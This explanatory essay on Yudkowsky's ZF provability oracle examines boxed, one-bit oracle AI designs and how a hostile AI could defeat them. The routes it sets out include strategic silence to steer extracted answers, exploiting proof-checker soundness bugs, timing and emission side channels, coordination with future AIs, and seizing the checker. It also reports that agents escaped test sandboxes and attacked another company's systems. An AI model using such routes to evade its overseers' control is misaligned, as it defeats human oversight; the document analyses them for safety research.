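# The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle: is it safe, and could it do anything decisive?

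## What the proposal is and how the dialogue reaches it

The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle (ZF oracle) is a thought experiment about getting useful work out of an artificial intelligence that nobody trusts. People choose a mathematical statement in advance and write it in a formal language. An AI far more capable than any human, sealed off from the world, tries to prove the statement from the standard axioms of mathematics. A simple program checks the attempt and sends out a single bit, which is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. The operators destroy the proof before anyone reads it.

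*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a short dialogue that ends with this device. Its writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of keeping advanced AI safe. One character, Alice, wants an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds safe. The other, Bob, keeps finding flaws in the idea. By the end, Bob grants that the ZF oracle might be safe but objects that it is useless.

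The dialogue is an unfinished draft from Arbital, an online reference on mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's makers gave it up in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong. The dialogue is undated, but *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, a LessWrong guide to Arbital's alignment pages, dates those pages to around 2015 to 2017. LessWrong's copy credits "Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al.", though *By Editor*, an archived index of Arbital, lists only Yudkowsky. Partway through, the polished prose stops at a reminder to "finish the conversation", and the rest is lower-case notes, often one line per speaker. The ZF oracle appears only in these notes, so some of the reasoning behind it has to be reconstructed.

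### Oracles, genies, boxes and proofs

*Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, defines an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A genie carries out a command in the world and then waits for the next one. The term "genie" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that a genie should be able to finish each command with a bounded amount of effort. Arbital's *Oracle* classes oracles as a subtype of genie whose only task is answering questions, but in the dialogue "Genie" means a machine that acts in the world.

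Boxing means isolating an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow, chosen output. According to Arbital's *Boxed AI*, the difficulty is finding an output that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to change the larger situation. The page gives the ZF oracle as an example of a design that may meet the first requirement but has no known way of meeting the second.

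ZF, or Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, is a list of axioms about sets from which mathematicians can derive most of mathematics. Adding the axiom of choice gives ZFC. LessWrong's *Formal Proof* defines a formal proof as a finite sequence of steps, each of which follows from axioms or earlier results by the permitted rules. Ordinary published proofs skip steps and rely on an expert to fill them in. A formal proof includes every step, so a program called a proof checker can confirm that each one obeys the rules without any mathematical insight. The ZF oracle depends on this checking being mechanical, even though finding a proof may take genius or superhuman ability.

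### From a question-answerer to a proof checker

Alice opens by asking why anyone would build an AI that does more than answer questions. Bob first replies that if the designers get the AI's goals wrong and it starts pursuing something other than answering, calling it an "oracle" protects nobody. The restriction works only as well as the designers can formalise "do nothing except answer questions", which is hard. When Alice insists that this must at least be easier than building a genie, Bob asks how much easier, and what would be lost by the restriction.

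Alice therefore stops relying on the AI's goals and proposes to confine it physically. The computer would sit in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots attached and one radio downlink for the answers, so a hostile AI would have no machinery to act with. Bob doubts that people can list every strategy open to something much smarter than they are. For example, the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the flow of electrons in transistors, which the AI's own computations govern. Alice responds by adding three nested layers of simulation and withholding all information about the hardware and the layers from the AI. She argues that the AI could not then work out how anything it controls relates to the radio signal, and that a tiny modulation of the signal could hardly end the world anyway.

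The dialogue continues as notes from this point, and Bob turns from unintended signals to the AI's answers, which it can use to manipulate the human who reads them. Alice proposes not to tell the AI about humans, but Bob replies that it might deduce a great deal from its own code. She then limits the answer to a few bits, too short for persuasion. Bob replies, "timing problem". An answer's arrival time also carries information. If the operators can distinguish 1,024 possible arrival times, a one-bit answer carries up to ten additional, unintended bits. Alice's fix ("time it, obviously") presumably means releasing every answer at a fixed time.

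Bob now asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its predicament with AI. This is a one-bit question with very high stakes, and nobody can check the answer. Alice argues that the answer can be trusted anyway, because the AI cannot coordinate with future AIs, whereas humans are honourable. She seems to mean that the AI would do better to bargain with people who keep their word than to bet on a successor it cannot make a deal with. Bob rejects the premise, citing "cognitive uncontainability", Arbital's term for people's inability to hold all of a smarter agent's options in their own minds. He replies that the AI can coordinate with future AIs and that there is proof of it, though the notes do not include the proof. Any answer the AI chooses might therefore be steering the world towards a hostile successor.

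This objection leads Alice to propose the ZF oracle, giving up questions whose answers people must take on trust. The AI will output proofs of predetermined theorems in ZF, a verifier will check them and return 0 or 1, and thermite will destroy the rest. Bob concedes, "I agree that this complete system might actually work", then turns to what it would be good for. The word "complete" suggests that the verifier is added to the earlier precautions. The policy question and the theorem both yield one bit, but the AI could give either answer to the policy question, while it can get a 1 from the verifier only by supplying a valid proof.

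### What a 1 and a 0 mean

Before the run, people fix a statement φ and a deadline. (The deadline is only implicit in the notes, but the timing problem requires one.) By the deadline, the AI gives the checker a string of symbols p. The checker returns 1 if p is a valid derivation of φ from the axioms of ZF, and 0 otherwise, whether p is a flawed proof, a correct proof of some other theorem, or blank. At the deadline, only this bit leaves the box.

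A 1 therefore means that ZF proves φ, even if the AI is dishonest, provided only that the checker works correctly. Concluding that φ is true also requires assuming that the axioms do not lead to falsehoods, and few mathematicians worry that they do.

A 0 is much weaker. It could mean that ZF has no proof of φ, that the AI failed to find one in time, or that the AI found one and withheld it, and these cases look identical from outside. The ZF oracle therefore differs from an oracle in the older sense of computability theory, an imaginary black box that answers every question of a given kind correctly. With an ideal provability oracle, "no" would mean that no proof exists. Such a box would be extremely powerful. A comment on *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know*, a LessWrong post, points out that knowing everything that follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic would mean knowing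 everything that follows from ZFC and every other formal system. This is because "ZFC proves φ" is itself a claim that a finite string exists, and arithmetic can encode such a string as a number. Alice's device offers nothing like this, since its 0s carry no guarantee.

Users can still get a guaranteed refutation of φ by submitting its negation as a second theorem, because a 1 on "not φ" is as reliable as a 1 on φ. A consistent theory never proves both a sentence and its negation. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, gives this as one of the standard definitions of consistency. The two runs have four possible results.

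| Verdict on φ | Verdict on "not φ" | What the users learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ZF proves φ |
| 0 | 1 | ZF refutes φ |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing certain: ZF may settle neither, or the AI may have failed or held back |
| 1 | 1 | ZF is inconsistent, or the checker is broken |

Some statements would get two 0s from even the most capable and willing AI. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which holds that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Assuming that ZF is consistent, Kurt Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZF cannot refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZF cannot prove it. Some statements about computer programs are also beyond ZF's reach. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes an explicit program that he and Adam Yedidia wrote for an idealised computer with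 7,918 internal states. The program runs forever, assuming that a certain stronger theory is consistent, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. If asked whether this program runs forever, the ZF oracle would return 0, although the true answer is yes.

Unprovability of this kind is always relative to a list of axioms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, any statement that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that adopts it as an axiom. Alice names ZF, whereas working mathematicians normally use ZFC, but the choice makes no difference for a large class of statements, the arithmetical ones, which are only about whole numbers. Gödel showed that inside any universe of sets obeying ZF, the "constructible" sets obey ZFC and contain exactly the same whole numbers. So if ZFC proves an arithmetical statement, the statement holds for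 the constructible sets, and it also holds in the whole universe because the numbers are the same. Since this is true of every universe obeying ZF, ZF proves the statement too.

The Riemann hypothesis, Alice's own example of something to ask, belongs to this class. Its usual form concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, but Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to an inequality about every whole number n from 1 upwards:

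σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The statement is still arithmetical even though it contains a logarithm and an exponential, because whole-number arithmetic can express approximations to them. A theorem about the behaviour of a computer program is also arithmetical, since the program's states and steps can be coded as numbers.

### What a restriction has to earn

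Early in the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Bob argue that an oracle is worth building instead of a genie only if it is enough safer or easier to build to make up for its smaller chance of a decisive success. Every later design has to pass this test. A genie able to build its own nanotechnology could protect people from other AIs becoming superintelligent, at least for a while. An oracle has no such direct route to a safer world. People could ask it how to build the nanotechnology, but an oracle that writes the code for a genie is no easier to build safely than a genie. Bob concludes that an oracle only "0.01% safer or 99.9% as difficult to build" would not make up for that smaller chance.

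Some invented probabilities illustrate the trade-off. Let s be the chance that a machine causes no catastrophe, and d the chance that it brings a decisive success if it causes none. Suppose a genie has s = 0.3 and d = 0.6, and an oracle has s = 0.9 and d = 0.1. The genie's overall chance of decisive success is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The oracle's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, half the genie's, although the oracle is three times as likely to be safe.

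That sum gives no value to a harmless failure, and the comparison depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that after a harmless failure the world still has some chance r of avoiding disaster by other means. The genie's total becomes 0.18 + 0.12r and the oracle's becomes 0.09 + 0.81r, so the oracle's is higher once r exceeds about 0.13. Bob's argument is therefore strongest for someone who thinks disaster is close to certain without a decisive act. A more hopeful reader who accepts the same figures for the two machines should prefer the oracle. A device with no chance of decisive success (d = 0) has a total of s × r, which is never better than the r that comes from building nothing.

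The "decisive success" in this calculation is called a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Such an act either secures a win for humanity or drastically raises the probability of one. One of the page's examples is a genie that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to work out how to make AI safe, but they would have centuries to think about it without having to race. Curing cancer does not qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

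"Pivotal" once covered any event with consequences on that scale, including the destruction of the world, so researchers had no clear term for the good ones alone. As of late 2021, the page uses "pivotal act" only for good outcomes and calls the bad ones existential catastrophes. The change does not affect the dialogue, where Bob's "pivotal achievement" already meant a good outcome.

Arbital also marks the term as guarded, meaning that its users expect people to stretch it and ask them not to. People may be tempted to stretch it when their project turns out to matter less than they had thought, because a series of possible effects can connect almost anything to the fate of the world. A researcher with a grant for AI safety might write about truck drivers losing their jobs to automation, and argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries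 are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step is possible, but the project is only one small influence among thousands, and the term is guarded to exclude such influences.

The page illustrates what counts as pivotal with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". The drawback of this definition is that fifty cards of the second kind would make a red ace certain if their effects added up, yet none of them would count as pivotal.

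## What a one-bit verdict protects against and what it leaves open

Bob's objections to Alice's earlier designs come from a wider debate about oracle AI, most of which concerns machines that answer in words. The main paper in that debate is *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012). One of their central worries is that an oracle far cleverer than its users could guess each user's weaknesses and find the argument or bribe that would persuade them to give it power. Altruists are also at risk, because the oracle could offer to end war and disease. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, quote this passage and list precautions that researchers have proposed. Operators can contain the machine physically and give it no means of moving objects. They can also limit it to yes-or-no answers, watch it inside a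 simulated world, or reset it after every question so that it cannot manipulate someone over a series of conversations.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom find weaknesses in the methods of control they examine. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an AI that acts freely, but is still potentially dangerous.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains most of the idea behind the ZF oracle. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes the relevant pages as saying that an oracle whose goals differ from its users' might still be useful. The useful questions are those whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and Bostrom's leading example is a mathematical proof. Where checking takes a lot of work, users can check a random sample and, if every sampled answer is right, trust most of the rest. Sampling fails for answers that nobody can check, such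 as the answer to Alice's question about the two policies, because a deceptive oracle may answer honestly only when it expects to be checked.

Bostrom's oracle outputs the proof, whereas Alice's device destroys it. Even a correct proof may be risky to read, because the AI can choose from many valid proofs the one that best serves its purposes.

### Counting the possible messages

Suppose the operators submit ten statements. Each verdict is a 0 or a 1, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts. If ZF proves only four of the statements, a sound checker returns 0 on the other six whatever the AI submits. The AI can supply or withhold a proof for each of the four, which leaves at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns. It therefore controls at most one bit per provable statement.

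Submitting statements together with their negations does not widen the choice of verdict patterns. If ZF is consistent, it proves at most one statement in each pair, so ten statements made up of five such pairs allow at most 2⁵ = 32 patterns.

| Output | Messages the AI can choose from |
|---|---|
| A page of 3,000 characters (letters and spaces only) | 27³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴²⁹⁴ |
| Ten yes-or-no answers that users take on trust | 1,024 |
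| Ten verdicts on five statements and their negations | at most 32 |
| Ten verdicts, with four of the statements provable | at most 16 |

Most of the strings in the first row are gibberish. But even if sensible English carries only about one bit per character, a common rough estimate, the page still allows some 10⁹⁰³ messages. That is ample room for a persuasive argument, while sixteen patterns of 0s and 1s are too few to convey one. Having few possible outputs does not limit the stakes, however, because if the operators have tied a large decision to one verdict, the AI can influence that decision by strategic silence, withholding a proof it could have given.

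### Three related designs

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two oracles that are meant to be safe even if the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible message would get it released. One of them, the low-bandwidth oracle, must pick its answer from a list that the operators believe contains no such message. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". The operators reward the oracle according to how good its answer turns out to be. For example, it might predict which company's shares will do best over the next week, and get a larger reward the higher that company ranks.

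This design assumes that the list is safe and that the AI cares only about the reward for its current answer. An AI with longer-term aims could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination. Separate oracles could do the same. Suppose five bits is the longest message the operators consider safe, and their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check the first half before running the second oracle. If they can check only the whole answer, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message.

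The ZF oracle only partly meets this condition. The checker confirms each 1 separately, but nothing confirms a 0. Operators who run ten theorems should therefore treat the ten verdicts as one message, even if a different AI attempts each theorem. The device does avoid another weakness of the low-bandwidth oracle, whose forecasts can make themselves true. Naming a share may push up its price, but whether ZF proves a statement does not depend on who hears the verdict.

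Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with self-fulfilling forecasts differently. Most of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with zero reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the forecast. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by writing a manipulative one. Its best answer is the value it expects F to have if the answer stays hidden.

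One test of this used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, company number i earned 26 − i. When the prediction became public, it earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company due to earn 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. The design also needs an automatic grader that the AI cannot manipulate. And if an answer is erased, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

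For a theorem, the correct answer is the same whether it is hidden or made public, and a proof checker can grade it at once. On LessWrong, Giammona suggested asking a counterfactual oracle for a machine-readable proof of a major theorem, with a theorem prover as the grader. People would still read the proof in most runs, so they would be relying on the AI to care only about its score. Nobody reads the proof that Alice's device produces, so the device prevents manipulation through the proof without that assumption. However, the AI still needs some reason to try, and the dialogue doesn't give one.

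The third design hides the whole computation. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program while the program and its output stay encrypted, so someone without the secret key can run the program but learns only its length. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposed running an untrusted AI in this form and asking it for the code of a "certifiably friendly" AI. The operators destroy the untrusted AI and test its output while the output is still encrypted. They then decrypt a single bit that shows whether the output passed. They run the new AI and decrypt its message only if it did.

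Christiano's security argument works by contradiction. If the untrusted AI could affect the outside world in a way that a computer could detect, an observer could tell its encrypted run from that of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. The argument assumes that the mathematical problem behind the encryption is intractable and that the AI never obtains the key. Computations that use the key can leak it as radiation, and Christiano suggested further protections against this. In 2010 the known encryption schemes were very inefficient.

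In the comments, Yudkowsky doubted that people would be able to verify that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano thought this was too pessimistic, but agreed that the weak point was the friendliness test rather than the quarantine. The ZF oracle replaces that test with proof checking, which people already know how to do. Its operators could also run the checker under Christiano's encryption and decrypt only the verdict.

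### Timing and isolation

The safety of Alice's device depends on several assumptions, and a fixed reply time is the easiest to meet. The operators need a clock outside the AI's control. They also need to cap the length of the proof, because otherwise the AI could submit one that keeps the checker running past the deadline. If the checker crashes or overruns, the output must be an ordinary 0, since a visible failure would give the AI a third possible message.

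Physical isolation is harder to guarantee, because computation gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation. Bostrom's book recounts an experiment that weakens Alice's case for keeping the AI ignorant of its hardware. An automatic search was set up to evolve an oscillator circuit without a capacitor, a component that seemed indispensable. The search had no information about radio built in, yet it produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers. But the search got feedback from the physical circuit, whereas a sealed AI might never learn what its emissions did outside. Christiano's encryption would help here too, because the computer's electrical activity would depend on data that looks random to anyone without the key.

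In July 2026 AI agents got out of supposedly isolated test environments and attacked another company's systems, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026).

One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that a boxed AI might influence its operators without sending any message, by creating "extraordinary people in its mind" and using the operators' concern for them as leverage. Christiano replied that if an AI can sway people without communicating, the danger exists before anyone boxes the AI, or even designs it.

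### The checker

Another commenter asked whether anyone would trust a proof system enough to act on a proof supplied by a hostile superintelligence. Sarma and Hay later considered a similar problem in computer algebra systems, which manipulate equations and integrals symbolically. They regarded these systems as primitive oracles for mathematics. Each is a large collection of algorithms that are not always compatible. In one of their examples, a system gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is meaningless when n = −1, where the answer is ln x. They warned that a superintelligent system might exploit such flaws. They saw proof checkers as a reason for confidence in formal proofs, and suggested that a result deserves more trust if two independently developed systems verify it.

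Events in the summer of 2026 showed the limits of that advice. Lean is a program for writing formal proofs, and its core component, the kernel, checks them. A "soundness bug" in a checker lets it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

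According to Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the disproof. But it was wrong. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the error to how Lean's kernel handles "nested inductive types", a complicated kind of definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour later.

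According to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026, Nanoda had a different, unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two independent checkers protect well against accidents, because an innocent mistake is unlikely to trigger a flaw in each, but they protect much less against an adversary who looks for both flaws and combines them.

Researchers found several other bugs that summer:

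- Patrick Hulin found one in the kernel with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release note of 22 July (2026). Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was unaffected.
- Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes another kernel bug, present in official versions as late as 4.33.0. Exporting the proof and running it through the same kernel again did not help, because the kernel recreated the same faulty rule.
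- Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. This flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a piece of text, so a sound kernel alone would not have been enough.

The problem is not peculiar to Lean. As Machine Logic notes, people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

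For the ZF oracle, such a bug would let the AI forge a 1. In the example of ten theorems, the AI could again choose among 1,024 patterns instead of 16, and the users could no longer trust any 1. They would also struggle to discover the problem because Alice's thermite destroys the evidence, whereas Kumar had published the proof that Gopinathan dissected. The operators could submit some statements they know to be false as traps, but a cautious AI would decline to prove those. However, if separate, simple hardware reads one bit at the deadline, even a checker under the AI's control can send only that bit.

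Alice's choice of ZF makes a reliable checker easier to build. Lean's kernel supports an elaborate language, and Kumar's disproof exploited one of its complicated features. A checker for ZF needs only the rules of elementary logic and a short list of axioms, so it can be small enough for people to inspect line by line and prove correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes progress towards such a proof for Lean, using a checker written in Lean itself, and this effort has already exposed one soundness bug. However, statements about complicated objects become very long in bare ZF, which gives people more opportunities to write the wrong thing.

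### The theorem as written

Even a perfect checker confirms only the formula that people wrote, which may not be the one they meant. Symbolic Software (2026) found such an error in a formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard. Developers verify their code against this specification. The error dated from the file's first version, in August 2024. The developers had set their tools to accept without proof that the relevant code matched the specification, so no check exposed the mismatch. The project's status file still listed that component as verified.

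The risk depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and many mathematicians know exactly how it should be stated, but a statement about a large program may run to thousands of lines of definitions. An AI that noticed a mistake in those definitions could prove the formula as written and let the users misread the resulting 1, without forging anything. Nobody reads the proof, so nobody would notice if it were suspiciously easy for a supposedly hard theorem. People can reduce the risk by checking the definitions and choosing the theorem themselves, whereas letting the AI propose theorems would give it a much wider output channel.

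### Building and training the AI

The one-bit limit applies to the finished device, but an AI can be dangerous while people are still building it. Yudkowsky's early essay *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, including what knowledge to acquire, how to search the possible answers, and how to improve its own code. A badly designed question-answerer might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to get proofs accepted might try to seize control of the checker. How far this applies to a theorem prover depends on whether superhuman proof-finding requires general planning or only a narrower kind of search.

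Developers would normally read an AI's failed proofs, inspect its logs and compare versions, each of which gives the AI a much wider output channel than one bit. They could avoid this in mathematics, because a checker can grade proofs automatically. They could seal the AI in with a large stock of theorems and train it on the checker's verdicts without reading any proofs. But they would have to seal it before it became capable enough to be dangerous, and would then have little information for diagnosing faults in its training. A bug in the checker would also do more harm during training, which would reward the AI for exploiting it.

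## How yes-or-no verdicts can yield full answers

Users of the ZF oracle can recover a complete answer by asking a series of well-chosen questions, even though a 1 shows only that a proof exists, not what the proof is. Most practical uses seem to require a complete answer, since someone who needs a design or a computer program gains little from learning that one exists.

### Provability and satisfiability

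A commenter on the Arbital page of Yudkowsky's dialogue called the device equivalent to a good SAT solver "up to a constant factor". A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. The commenter preferred this description because it was more familiar and closer to practice. Someone replied accepting the comparison, but expected many readers to find it easier to imagine what they could do with a theorem they knew to be true.

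Both tasks belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. The certificate is a setting of the variables for a formula and a proof for a theorem. Finding a certificate can be far harder than checking one, because a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible settings. SAT is as hard as any problem in NP. The LessWrong post *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* points out that a fast method for even a restricted form of SAT would solve every other problem in NP, including many planning problems.

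To turn a question about proofs into a SAT problem, take the statement "φ has a ZF proof of at most n bits". Use one variable for each bit of the proof, and write out the checker's operations on those bits as one large formula. The settings that make the formula true then correspond to the valid proofs. Conversely, anyone who has a setting that satisfies a formula can turn it into a short proof that the formula is satisfiable, by listing the values and working through the formula. (The usual translations lengthen the problem by slightly more than a constant factor, which makes no difference here.)

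The equivalence requires the limit n, which the ZF oracle's cap on proof length supplies. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* shows that an ideal provability oracle with no such cap could tell whether any program halts. If a program halts, a proof exists that lists every step it takes, however many there are, so if no such proof exists, the program runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this question in every case, but a program can always settle a SAT problem eventually by trying every setting of its variables.

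The comparison with a SAT solver also assumes an AI that answers whenever it can. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagined a genie that answers questions only by pointing to evidence that any competent person can check. If this genie produces no evidence, its users learn that none exists, but a 0 from the ZF oracle does not guarantee that there is no proof.

### Fixing the answer bit by bit

Christiano had described a version of the ZF oracle, and a way to get full answers from it, in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a companion to the post on encrypted boxes. Christiano imagines a brilliant genie that hates humanity and is trapped in a bottle behind a filter. Like Alice's verifier, the filter reports only whether the genie has supplied a valid proof, always after exactly ten minutes.

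The users first ask a genie for a proof one bit long. They then ask a new genie for a proof two bits long, and continue until one succeeds at some length L. Next they ask whether a proof of length L begins with 0. If a genie finds one, they keep the 0 and move on to the second bit. Otherwise they try 1. They end up with the shortest proof the genies could find and, among those of that length, the first in dictionary order. As long as every genie produces a proof whenever it can, none of them can choose among the valid proofs.

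The procedure stops the AI from searching for a deadly answer among many safe ones, but the answer can still be harmful. Christiano mentions the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity, in which case the procedure would probably find a deadly one.

The method takes about two questions per bit, one to find the proof's length and one to determine its content. In the comments, the user jimrandomh calculated that the total checking time grows roughly as n² for a proof of n bits, compared with n · 2ⁿ for a computer that tries every string. Running the AI so many times could take much more computation than the checking. A proof a trillion bits long would need about two trillion runs.

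Christiano also sketched a method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof of that length. The users first find the length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. They then add random constraints, each of which rules out about half of all possible proofs. If N valid proofs exist, about N/2ᵏ of them satisfy k constraints. Another halving search of about 40 questions finds the k at which only one or two valid proofs remain. The users adjust the constraints until exactly one proof can pass, and the filter then lets a genie send that proof out in full.

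### How silence restores the choice

A small formula shows what happens if the AI does not always answer:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

Exactly two of the eight possible settings satisfy it, 010 and 101, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Suppose the users ask for the solution that comes first in dictionary order, 010, but the AI would prefer them to have 101.

| Digit | AI that always answers | AI that stays silent once |
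|---|---|---|
| First | Starts with 0? **1** | Starts with 0? **0** (silent). Starts with 1? **1** |
| Second | Starts with 00? **0**. Starts with 01? **1** | Starts with 10? **1** |
| Third | Is it 010? **1** | Is it 100? **0**. Is it 101? **1** |
| Result | 010 | 101 |

The users see nothing wrong, because every verdict in the right-hand column after the one silence is correct and 101 is a solution. On problems of any size, the AI can steer the users to any valid answer it can find by staying silent whenever a "yes" would lead away from the answer it prefers.

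The 80-question method is even more vulnerable to manipulation. Suppose valid proofs can meet up to 500 random constraints, and the AI stays silent when the users ask about 480. The halving search then settles on 479, even if the AI answers every later question honestly. About 2²¹ (two million) proofs satisfy 479 constraints, and the AI that sends the final message can choose among them.

One defence, suggested by the commenter jsteinhardt under Christiano's post, is to ask only questions with a single valid answer, such as the prime factors of a number in increasing order. If the AI does not prove the correct digit, it cannot prove the other one either, so both verdicts are 0 and the users can tell that it has failed or held back. But the users must know beforehand that only one answer is valid, and most design problems have many.

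Another defence is to demand a proof of every "no". In the example, the AI can easily prove that no solution starts with 00, because 00 breaks the formula's first condition, but it cannot prove that no solution starts with 0, because one does. The users would therefore get neither a "yes" nor a proven "no", and would not be misled into trying 1. The commenter Oscar Cunningham proposed a similar defence, which was to require a proof that the answer is the shortest possible. Christiano replied that a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but probably could not prove that their proof was the shortest.

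A "no" may have no short proof, even when a "yes" would. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue without giving all three members of any Pythagorean triple (such as 3, 4 and 5) the same colour, and such a colouring fits in less than a kilobyte. In 2016 researchers used a SAT solver to show that no such colouring reaches 7,825, and the proof filled about 200 terabytes. If every unsatisfiable formula had a reasonably short proof, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a quickly checkable certificate. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

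### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

Christiano's own solution to genies withholding proofs was to give them an incentive to produce them. Each genie wants to return to its own world even more than it wants to destroy humanity, so the users release it if it produces a valid proof and destroy it otherwise. The genie cannot fake a valid proof, so it can only be dishonest by withholding one, which would lead to its destruction.

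The machine equivalent would be an AI whose only goal is that people press a reward button before a punishment button. Christiano thought such an AI would be much easier to build than one that shares human values. But he already recognised in the post that an AI might accept punishment if it expected a later AI, whose escape it had helped, to press its reward button many times. The AI therefore had to care most about which button was pressed first.

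In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that the genies could cooperate without contact. Each could predict that the others were in the same situation and reasoning the same way, so all could settle on the same plan. They would not need similar goals, as long as each did better by cooperating. In an example from another commenter, nshepperd, the genies want paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons, and all stay silent unless the proof contains information that would lead people to release an AI serving a compromise between these goals. Bob probably has the same idea in mind when he insists in the dialogue that the AI "can totally coordinate" with future AIs.

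*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a mathematical model of cooperation between similar agents that have different values and can never interact. In this model, an agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too, so all of them can gain.

jimrandomh argued against Yudkowsky that the genies had nothing to offer one another. If a genie cares first about avoiding its own punishment, no favour from a later genie can make up for being destroyed. Christiano gave the same defence. It is sound for an AI with exactly those goals, but jimrandomh doubted that a real AI would have them. For example, an AI that expected to control the universe might also expect to find a way to undo its punishment. Yudkowsky added that what people could do once they knew how to give an AI stable goals was "a whole different topic" from boxing. The defence's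 dependence on the AI's goals is a serious problem for the scheme, because the box was meant to get useful work from an AI whose goals nobody could rely on.

In one of two notes later added to the post, Christiano conceded that the argument for honesty had a gap, and compared it to an argument about Newcomb's problem. There, a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box, and puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind. Whatever the boxes already contain, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, yet people who take only the opaque box usually end up much richer. Christiano rejected the argument for taking both boxes, but recognised that similar reasoning supported the claim that each genie would save itself. Nobody knew how to prove what a rational agent would do in such a case. An AI might even refuse a reward because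 it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real reward depended on refusing the simulated one.

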